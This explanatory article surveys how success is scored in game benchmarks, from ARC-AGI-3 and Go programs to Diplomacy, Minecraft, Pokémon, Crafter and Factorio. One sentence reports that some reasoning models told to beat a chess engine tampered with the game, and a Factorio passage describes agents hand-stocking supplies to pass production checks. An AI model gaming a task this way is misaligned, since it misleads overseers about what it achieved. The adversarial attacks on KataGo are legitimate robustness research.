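A player can also reach a hidden goal without working it out. In a competition on early versions of the games in 2025, the winning program, StochasticGoose, learned which actions change the screen and concentrated on those. It completed 18 levels, but used 255,964 actions to do so. For the full test, *ARC-AGI-3* sets a limit of one win in 10,000 attempts for random play, though it tolerates some lucky wins on tutorial levels. It also scores a player by how few actions each level takes:

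$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the number of actions the agent used to complete level $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is a human baseline, roughly the median among testers who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores $(10/20)^2 = 25\%$, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In official tests, ARC Prize would stop the agent before it reached 100 actions, because the limit is five times the human median. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes before each one.

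The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* also squares the 1.15, which would allow a score of 132%. But the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum, and *Memento 3* (2026), a paper about an agent for these games, gives the same rule as above.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. An agent that completes only the first four levels can't score more than 66.7%, however efficient it is.

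*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed all its levels. Games that failed this check went back to their designers, so the 100% was a condition for including a game, not a measure of how well a typical person plays. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

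### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

Language models at first scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% to find out why. AI coding tools compared each model's reasoning with a written solution to the game, and a person checked the findings. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wasn't visible in the normal test, so the analysis of this model relies on separate runs that prompted it to explain itself.

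The most common failure was noticing what an action does but not how it helps reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a container and pour paint from it to copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. By step 4, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified a key that rotates the container, and by step 6 it had observed another key pour the paint. But it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

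Models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the map and the symbol, as a version of Breakout. Such a mistake wastes actions on moves that make sense only in the other game. Something similar happened when people saw a princess and stopped looking for other rewards.

A model could also complete a level for the wrong reason. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleports the active character. Level 1 could be completed despite this mistake, but level 2 required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

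This last failure occurred because a win counts only against theories that predicted no win, so it can't expose a false theory that predicted one. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses about the goal by heading for a state where its current theory predicts success. If the agent gets there and nothing happens, the theory is wrong. This test would catch many bad guesses, but not the one in ka59, where the wrong theory led to a win.

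The two models also tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but often didn't act on them. In ka59, for example, it recognised the two target outlines and the second character it could switch to, but never committed to a plan based on them.

Successful players also compare new games with familiar ones, so doing this isn't a mistake in itself. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games. They compared 144 successful human playthroughs with 119 successful ones by language models that had extra software for memory and planning. People made comparisons with something outside the game in 25.7% of their playthroughs, and models did so in 21.8%. For example, one person thought an object was a teleport pipe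 from the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea.

People in this study sometimes guessed a goal before reaching it. In a maze game, one player identified a green endpoint as the goal before action 14 and reached it at action 23. Of the rules and goals they recognised, people guessed 4.0% before seeing them take effect, while the models guessed between 7.3% and 11.3%. People corrected 11 of their 15 false conclusions, and the models corrected 451 of 593. But people don't say everything they think, and Liu and colleagues included only successes in these comparisons, so the results don't show how often a false idea ruins an attempt.

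### How much of the failure was forgetting?

A simpler cause of some low scores was the harness, the software that connects a language model to the game and controls what it sees and remembers. When OpenAI examined how its model GPT-5.6 Sol played, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

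OpenAI then ran the test with two settings from its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. The second, compaction, summarises a record that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but the model and the games were the same in both tests, so the gain must have come from what the model could remember.

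ARC Prize gave every model the same simple harness because this makes scores easier to compare, and because a specially built harness can contain its designer's ideas about how to solve the games. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need this kind of outside help with a new task.

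François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's result by separating these two kinds of help. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test but accepted general settings available to every customer, if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The article also describes a dispute over whether the common harness was fair, since it may have used an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Anthropic's models already had.

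ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model. The main steps in the official scores, all on the semi-private games, are as follows.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release in March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
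| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* still gave the same Astra scores on 28 October 2026.

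The 0.50% is a revised figure. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and a top score of 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The human baseline was then the second-best of the ten testers, which is harder to match than the later baseline. OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3% on the easier public games, so that score doesn't belong in the table either and doesn't show that Sol beat Opus 5.

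Astra's results suggest that memory made a large difference. ARC Prize tested it at six reasoning settings, from none to the maximum. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, where the lowest score came with reasoning set to none. Better memory alone shouldn't have brought Astra this close to a perfect score if it were poor at working out hidden goals.

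At maximum reasoning on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

But forgetting doesn't explain all of the early failures. Opus 4.7 had seen both parts of the cd82 solution within six steps, when the record of play was probably still too short for the harness to cut. Models also improved from 0.50% to 62.7% on the Standard harness in about six months. Part of that gain may come from better note-taking. Astra recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for a change to one of the mechanisms. The early scores probably reflected both weak inference and lost memory, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

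Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped the newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of these games had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results fit Ning's suggestion that the model had trained on games of this type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

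ARC Prize describes the goals in its games as closed-ended and doesn't claim that Astra's scores make it a general intelligence. Every level has a win condition that a designer wrote and the program checks, so even on a new puzzle, a model that can remember its attempts can try one guess after another until the level number goes up. Many implicit objectives, such as helping someone build in Minecraft, don't provide this confirmation.

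## What does a win condition leave unsaid in board games?

The win condition in chess or Go is usually an incomplete objective, even though the rules are published and a program can check who has won. People usually want more from a board-game program than wins, and in Go even deciding who has won takes some judgement that human players supply without thinking about it.

### How AlphaZero learns from wins and losses

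In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero with the reward already described for chess (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). The program started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position $s$ and produces a probability for each legal move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$ that estimates how the game will end. Before each move, the program runs a search that builds a tree of possible continuations. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves that look good or that the search hasn't tried much, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the estimate goes into the average for every move that led there. After many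 passes, the search has visited some moves far more often than others. These visit counts give move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ that are better than $\mathbf{p}$, and the program uses them to pick its move.

When the game ends, every position in it gets the final result $z$ as a label, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

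The first term is small when the network's estimate was close to the game's result, and the second is small when its move probabilities were close to those from the search. The third penalizes large weights. A better network guides better searches, which produce better games to learn from.

AlphaZero copes with a reward that comes only at the end of a game by learning from millions of games. A position that followed a bad mistake still gets +1 if the player went on to win, so a single label is poor evidence of the position's value. Over many games, positions that usually lead to wins end up with higher estimates. In chess, AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest, although some people later disputed the match conditions.

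### Winning by half a point

The reward gives a guaranteed draw the same value as an even chance of winning or losing, which is wrong for a player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament. It also doesn't depend on how long the game took or, in Go, on the margin of victory.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, and capture stones by surrounding them. At the end, each player gets a point for every place on the grid they occupy or surround. The second player typically gets 7.5 extra points, so there are no ties. Suppose move A wins by half a point with probability 0.95, and move B wins by 20 points with probability 0.90. Their expected rewards are

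$$A: \; 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90 \qquad B: \; 0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times (-1) = 0.80$$

The program chooses A, and it would do the same if B won by 200 points. A Go player in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* complains about the effect of this in AlphaGo, an earlier program from the same company. When AlphaGo was far ahead, it made moves that gave points away. A person studying its games can't easily tell whether such a move is strong or merely good enough to win.

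KataGo, David Wu's open-source Go program, includes the score margin in its objective. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives two reasons: people use the program to analyse their own games, and they play handicap games against it, in which the weaker player gets free moves at the start. The stronger side may begin so far behind that every move looks like a loss, and a win-loss reward then gives the program almost no basis for choosing a move.

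For a final score difference $x$, KataGo's objective is

$$U(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is the usual +1 or −1. In the second, $b$ is the width of the board, $x_0$ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, and $c$ sets how much the margin matters. The arctangent rises steeply near $x_0$ and flattens far from it, so a few likely extra points raise the total meaningfully, but a small chance of an enormous win adds little.

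For most of the main training run, $c$ was 0.4. If KataGo predicts a 10-point win, and any loss would be by half a point, move A is worth about 0.78 and move B about 0.90, so KataGo chooses B. The margin term lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so any win is still worth more than any loss. But the margin does more than break ties, since here KataGo gives up five percentage points of winning probability for a bigger win. The rules of Go don't determine this tradeoff. It depends on $c$, which Wu started at 0.5 and lowered after two days of training.

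KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. These predictions aren't part of the objective, but they speed up learning. The final ownership directly shows which part of the board the network misjudged, which the result alone doesn't. With this and several other improvements, KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computing that comparable programs had used.

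### Which stones are dead?

A game of Go ends when both players pass. They then agree on which remaining stones are dead, meaning their owner couldn't save them if play continued, and remove these before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee.

A program that scores games automatically can't rely on such an agreement, so computer Go commonly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The result is normally the same as under human scoring if players capture dead stones before they pass.

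Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to fence off one corner and scatter weak stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. Most people would consider this an easy win for KataGo. But KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. The attacker got the points for its corner, while KataGo got nothing for the empty areas that the scattered stones touched.

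This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo with its search turned off. Without search, KataGo still plays about as well as a top-100 European player, but the attacker loses to amateurs. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers concede that KataGo was in a way right to expect a win, because it could easily have captured most of the scattered stones.

Several Go players on LessWrong objected that the attacker had won a different game from the one KataGo was playing. They argued that KataGo had won under the rules people use. One thought KataGo deserved credit for playing the way its human users would want instead of playing to a computer scoring rule.

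Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and that its network receives the current rules as an input. They had also turned off the optional settings that make KataGo pass earlier to suit human opponents. The training rules differed from standard Tromp-Taylor in one way, by letting a player leave dead stones inside territory that would be safe however many moves in a row the opponent made. KataGo's territory in the example games wasn't safe in this strict sense, so KataGo would have lost under either version. One of the critics checked this and withdrew his objection.

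The effect of search also supports the reply. Once KataGo examined more than about eight positions per move, its search showed that passing would lose, and it played on. It therefore had the correct win condition, but its network hadn't learned to recognise when passing was dangerous. In the terms used earlier for failing agents, it lacked a skill, not a goal. Another commenter accepted this but didn't think the fault was worth fixing, because such positions hardly ever come up and people rarely use KataGo with so little search.

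A second attack by Wang and colleagues doesn't depend on how dead stones are counted. They stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the original attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They then trained a new attacker, which lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures it all. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The new attacker won 95.7% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

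In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including nine rounds of training against new attackers. For each defence, they were able to train a new attacker that defeated it. They suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. KataGo's win condition covers every possible opponent, but during training KataGo mostly had to beat copies of itself, which had the same weakness.

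AlphaZero and KataGo can choose only legal moves, so they can win only by playing the game. A language model may have other options. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some reasoning models told to beat a chess engine interfered with the game instead of playing it.

### Predicting the move a person would make

People who want a practice opponent at their own level don't need the strongest possible program. Chess sites usually weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it can search. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this makes the engine play more like a human. They took positions from games on the website Lichess and checked how often each program chose the move the human player had made.

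Limiting Stockfish's search made it weaker but didn't make it play more like a weak player. Every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, matched human moves more often overall, but it did so about as often at every skill level.

The researchers then built Maia, which uses a similar network but learns from human games to predict the move the person played, good or bad. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar rating. Maia doesn't search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points.

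| Program | Highest accuracy | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 1 move deep | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

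In this table, a move means a move by one side, and the ratings run from 1100 to 1900.

Maia is a form of behavioural cloning, so it also learns people's mistakes, and it predicted blunders better than the engines did. No such program can predict moves with close to 100% accuracy, because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest version, Maia-3, reaches 57.1% on a test where the original scores 51.6%.

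Monroe and colleagues also used their network design in Leela, where it learned from games the engine had played against itself and added more than 100 Elo points of playing strength. The same design can therefore produce a convincing club player or a program that beats Stockfish, depending on which moves it learns to predict.

Even a very accurate Maia models a typical player at a given rating, but someone preparing for a match may want to practise against a particular opponent. *Matilda* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had adapted Maia to individuals and gained 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games from each player. Its own method starts from Maia-3's predictions and learns how strong players and individuals depart from them.

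### Searching without drifting away from human play

Pure imitation has trouble with strong players, probably because they calculate ahead and Maia doesn't. Ordinary search, on the other hand, leads to moves that people wouldn't consider. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a compromise called piKL. It looks for a policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

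$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value that the search gives to move $a$, and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would play it, according to a network trained on human games. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the program's choices move away from human ones. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

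Suppose people play a solid move 60% of the time and a sharp one 5% of the time, and the search assigns them values of 0.1 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the program plays the solid move about ten times as often as the sharp one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it still plays the solid move slightly more often, but with $\lambda = 0.05$, it plays the sharp move more than four times as often as the solid one. A move that people never play has $\tau(a) = 0$, so the program never plays it, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

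*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that, with suitable values of $\lambda$, piKL predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much more strongly. Whether a program should stay close to human play in a game like chess depends on what the user wants, but in games where players have to cooperate, staying close to human play can also determine whether the program wins.

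### Why self-play misses human conventions

AlphaZero trained without any human games, yet it found the twelve most popular human chess openings. In two-player games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. That is the right target for self-play, but programs can fall far short of it in practice. KataGo, which learned Go mainly through self-play, can be beaten by opponents that exploit its misjudgment of rings of stones.

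That guarantee does not extend to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit attacking an equally strong one needs support from another unit, which may belong to a different player. Nobody gets far without help from other players, so each player has to judge who will cooperate.

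*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned a version of Diplomacy without messages purely by self-play. It became superhuman in games with only two powers. In games with all seven, a single DORA did no better than average against six agents that had learned from human games. One of those agents lost heavily when it played against six DORAs.

All of these agents had the same win condition, but they couldn't infer from it how the other players would behave. DORA had learned conventions that work among copies of itself, much as driving on the left works as long as everyone does it. Practising against more copies would only have reinforced those conventions.

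More computing power wouldn't solve this either, as *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out. If agents could send each other messages and learned only by self-play, they would almost certainly not end up using English, because any shared code would work just as well. The paper's agent, Diplodocus, combines self-play with a penalty for moving away from human play, as in piKL. In a 200-game tournament that included expert players, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

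Cicero, which Meta presented later in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, exchanging messages in English with the other players. The rules allow players to lie in these messages. A planner related to piKL used the messages to help predict what the other players would do, and chose Cicero's moves. A language model trained on human Diplomacy games then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

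Self-play can fail in the same way even when the players want the same thing. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints and share a single score. Two copies of an agent that train together might learn to use a hint about red cards to mean "play your newest card", which a human partner couldn't know. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* addresses this by keeping the agent close to a fixed model of human play throughout training, so that it can't develop a private code. Building that model takes a large collection of human games, which nobody has for a newly invented game.

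## How is success measured in open-world games?

In an open-world game, the player roams a large map and chooses what to do next. Unlike a board game, it may have no final result, or one that takes dozens of hours to reach. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes Minecraft as having no specific reward to maximise and no fixed storyline. To compare agents in such games, researchers count things that a program can read from the game, such as items, badges or factory output, and their choice of what to count determines which way of playing looks best.

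### The road to a diamond

The best-known goal in Minecraft research is to obtain a diamond, a rare item found deep underground. In the *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022), the agent starts at a random place in a newly generated world and sees a 64 × 64 pixel view and a list of what it is carrying. It has to make the right tools before it can mine a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) divides the route into twelve items, and the agent earns a reward the first time it obtains each one in an attempt. The agent collects a log and makes planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. With this pickaxe it mines cobblestone, which it makes into a stone pickaxe and a furnace. It then mines iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelts the ore into an ingot in the furnace, and makes an iron pickaxe, which it uses to mine a diamond.

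In Minecraft, a program can check the milestones on the way to a diamond exactly by looking at what the agent is carrying. These milestones also distinguish between weak agents. If only the diamond counted, an agent that regularly smelts iron but never finds a diamond would score zero, the same as one that never cuts down a tree.

Someone still has to decide how much each item is worth. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a version of the task in which later items bring exponentially larger rewards. Suppose the first item is worth 1 point and each later item is worth twice the one before. The first eleven items are then worth 2,047 points in total, and the diamond alone is worth 2,048. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe every time but never finds a diamond averages 2,047 points. An agent that collects every item, including the diamond, in half its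 attempts and gets nothing otherwise averages 2,047.5. If every item were worth one point, the first agent would lead by 11 points to 6.

The diamond chain gives no credit for anything off its path, so a player who spends a month building a cathedral may score lower than one who digs straight down. Players also never lose credit for setbacks. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test by Vals AI, in which GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI system in the test. It then stored its best items in a chest, and an exploding monster destroyed both the chest and the bed that marked its restart point. Astra spent the next several hours doing little except farming potatoes. These losses would not change a score based on the furthest point reached.

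### Badges and story events in Pokémon

The early Pokémon games have a clearer goal than Minecraft. The player catches and trains creatures, beats eight gym leaders to earn eight badges, then wins a final series of battles to become champion. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a test that uses two games of this type, detects each badge by matching the message that appears on screen when the player receives it.

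According to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*, David Hershey of Anthropic values Pokémon as a quantitative way to evaluate models. He started the livestream Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025, and independent developers followed with streams for GPT and Gemini. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to finish Pokémon Red in several runs and sometimes got stuck for days in maze-like areas. Gemini did better, and Google's chief executive celebrated a win on stage in 2025.

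These results don't show by themselves that Gemini was the better player, because the streams used different harnesses. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, Gemini's harness read part of the game's memory and overlaid some of this information on a screenshot. It also kept a text map of every place the agent had explored and had Gemini summarise its play every 100 turns. A separate tool prompted Gemini to work through the boulder puzzles near the end of the game. Google also ran different Gemini models in the same harness and found that the choice of model strongly affected performance. Comparing models in the same harness does give evidence about the models, though the number of badges still depends partly on the harness.

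In September 2026, a system called Jev finished Pokémon Red with an unusual amount of help. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that Jev doesn't read the screen or write text. The developer's software, or harness, gave it a list of options with facts about each, and Jev picked one. When Jev got stuck, Claude Opus 5 examined the game log and changed the options or their wording. The project's record of changes to the harness has 474 entries. In another developer's first version, where Jev chose the buttons directly, it never left the starting town. Jev got all eight badges, but Opus 5 and the developer did much of the work of finding problems and working around them.

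Even with a common harness, models that earn the same badge can differ greatly in how long they take. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how many frames of game time a model needs to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue. The approximate times below are converted from frames at the Game Boy's rate of about 60 per second.

| Player | Frames to first badge | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
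| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

Counting badges would give all three models the same score. Speed is also a flawed measure, because a player can save time early by not training the team it will need later. *ASH* (2026), which introduces an agent for Pokémon Emerald, notes that the choice of a first Pokémon can help decide a battle dozens of hours later.

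Milestones can also be unevenly spaced. The agent in *ASH* reached 11.2 story milestones on average, compared with 9 for the next best system, but a person covers that difference in about 15 minutes. The milestones cluster near the beginning of the game, so a two-milestone lead usually represents more progress later in the game.

### Crafter's 22 achievements

A list of achievements can allow more than one path. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, the simplified Minecraft-like game that Lidayan and colleagues used to study how people explore. It has 22 achievements, including drinking water, defeating a zombie, waking up safely after sleeping and collecting a diamond. Some depend on others, but many can be completed in any order.

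The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, which is one life in the game, up to 10,000 steps. It also loses 0.1 for each health point it loses and gains 0.1 for each one it recovers. To compare agents, however, Hafner uses a different number. For each achievement $i$, he calculates the percentage of episodes $s_i$ in which the agent unlocked it, and combines the $N = 22$ percentages into a score:

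$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each percentage so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. Suppose one agent unlocks every achievement in 10% of its episodes. Its score is $\exp(\ln 11) - 1 = 10\%$. A second agent unlocks two achievements every time and the other 20 never. Its score is

$$\exp\left(\frac{2 \ln 101}{22}\right) - 1 \approx 0.52\%$$

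The two agents have almost equal average success rates, 10% and 9.1%, but the formula gives the first a score nearly twenty times higher because it strongly favours breadth.

Hafner chose this score because, he argues, collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of never is a meaningful improvement, while collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% is not. In the formula, the first change adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the sum and the second adds $\ln(96/91) \approx 0.05$. The score therefore gives more weight to rare achievements without requiring anyone to rank them by difficulty.

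His results from 2021 show the difference in practice. DreamerV2, PPO and Rainbow are reinforcement learning methods, and the returns are undiscounted.

| Player | Score | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 |

DreamerV2 earned more than 60% of the human return but only a fifth of the human score. PPO had a higher score than Rainbow but a lower reported return, although the returns are too uncertain to say which was higher. Rainbow learned to drink and find food, while PPO also occasionally collected coal and made stone tools, which count heavily toward the score. More recent work, such as *CrafterDojo* (2025), reports both return and score.

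The score counts only the achievements on the list. Hafner saw trained agents dig tunnel systems and build bridges and houses, but none of these is a listed achievement, so they raise the score only if they help the agent unlock one. The score also includes every episode from the agent's first million steps, starting when it knew nothing, so it measures how quickly the agent learns as well as how well it plays in the end.

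### Counting what a factory produces

Achievement lists have a maximum, and a strong enough agent will reach it. Factorio, a game about building automated factories, offers a measure with no maximum. The player begins by gathering ore and making simple items by hand, then builds machines and conveyor belts that do this work, and can eventually launch a rocket. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) connects language models to the game through Python. The model writes a short program to place a drill or connect two machines, then reads the output or error message and writes another program.

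In open play, Hopkins and colleagues instruct the agent to build the largest factory possible. They measure success mainly by the production score, which is the total value of everything the agent has produced, with items that are more complex to make valued more highly. They also count milestones, such as making a new kind of item or researching a technology.

The two measures can show very different gaps between models. After 5,000 steps, the median run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a production score of 293,206 and 28 milestones, compared with 54,998 and 26 for Llama-3.3-70B. The models were about equal on milestones, but Claude had produced more than five times as much value. It had invested in research that unlocked electric drills, which raised its production score by half late in the run.

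A production total can also reward pointless work. Gemini 2.0 made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps. Only the first chest could count as a new milestone, but later chests should still have raised the production score, which counts everything produced. This weakness matters less as agents improve, because an automated factory eventually produces far more than an agent working by hand.

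Hopkins and colleagues also set 24 bounded tasks, called lab-play, and increased the number to 33 in the published version. The agent starts with everything it needs and has to build a production line for one item. A typical task requires the line to produce 16 items, such as plastic bars, in 60 seconds. The simplest task needs at most two machines, and the hardest needs close to 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original tests, with a success rate of 21.9%.

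Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-v3 could build simple automated factories in lab-play but rarely tried to in open play. Hopkins and colleagues attribute this to weak goal-setting, since the models chose short-sighted objectives when given no specific one. But lab-play also gives the agent all its materials and unlocks every technology, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a goal.

The project's page, *Factorio Learning Environment*, reports that the strongest models of September 2025 were the first to succeed at some tasks in the harder half of the set. But many of them carried supplies by hand or filled chests with parts, so a machine could run for a while without a working supply line. The agent has to leave its factory alone for 60 seconds before the test begins to help catch this, but a large enough stock can outlast that minute. The team says higher production targets would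 make working by hand impractical.

A year later, Madden (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time. This was one person's run with his own Python library and the enemies turned off, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier scores. It is still a large improvement on his previous attempts with GPT-5.5, which had failed to use conveyor belts at all. Sol never managed to connect some of the later parts of its factory, so it repeatedly ferried supplies between them. The rocket launch is a milestone, but Sol reached it without the fully automated factory that a launch normally suggests.

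### Tasks with and without a test

Another approach is to set many different tasks and report how many the agent completes. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,581 Minecraft tasks that a program can check, which they call programmatic tasks. Each has a description, starting conditions and a success function

$$f_S : s_t \to \{0, 1\}$$

which takes the current state of the world $s_t$ and returns 1 if the agent has succeeded. The tasks involve surviving for a number of days, gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. Obtaining one diamond, the goal of an entire competition, is just one of them.

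Fan and colleagues also collected 1,560 creative tasks, which have a description and starting conditions but no success function. They wrote 216 themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the other 302 with the language model GPT-3. Examples include building a haunted house with a zombie inside and racing on the back of a pig. A program could check for the zombie, but checking whether a house looks haunted is as hard to program as checking whether a picture of a waterfall is scenic. They therefore judged success on these tasks with a model trained on Minecraft videos.

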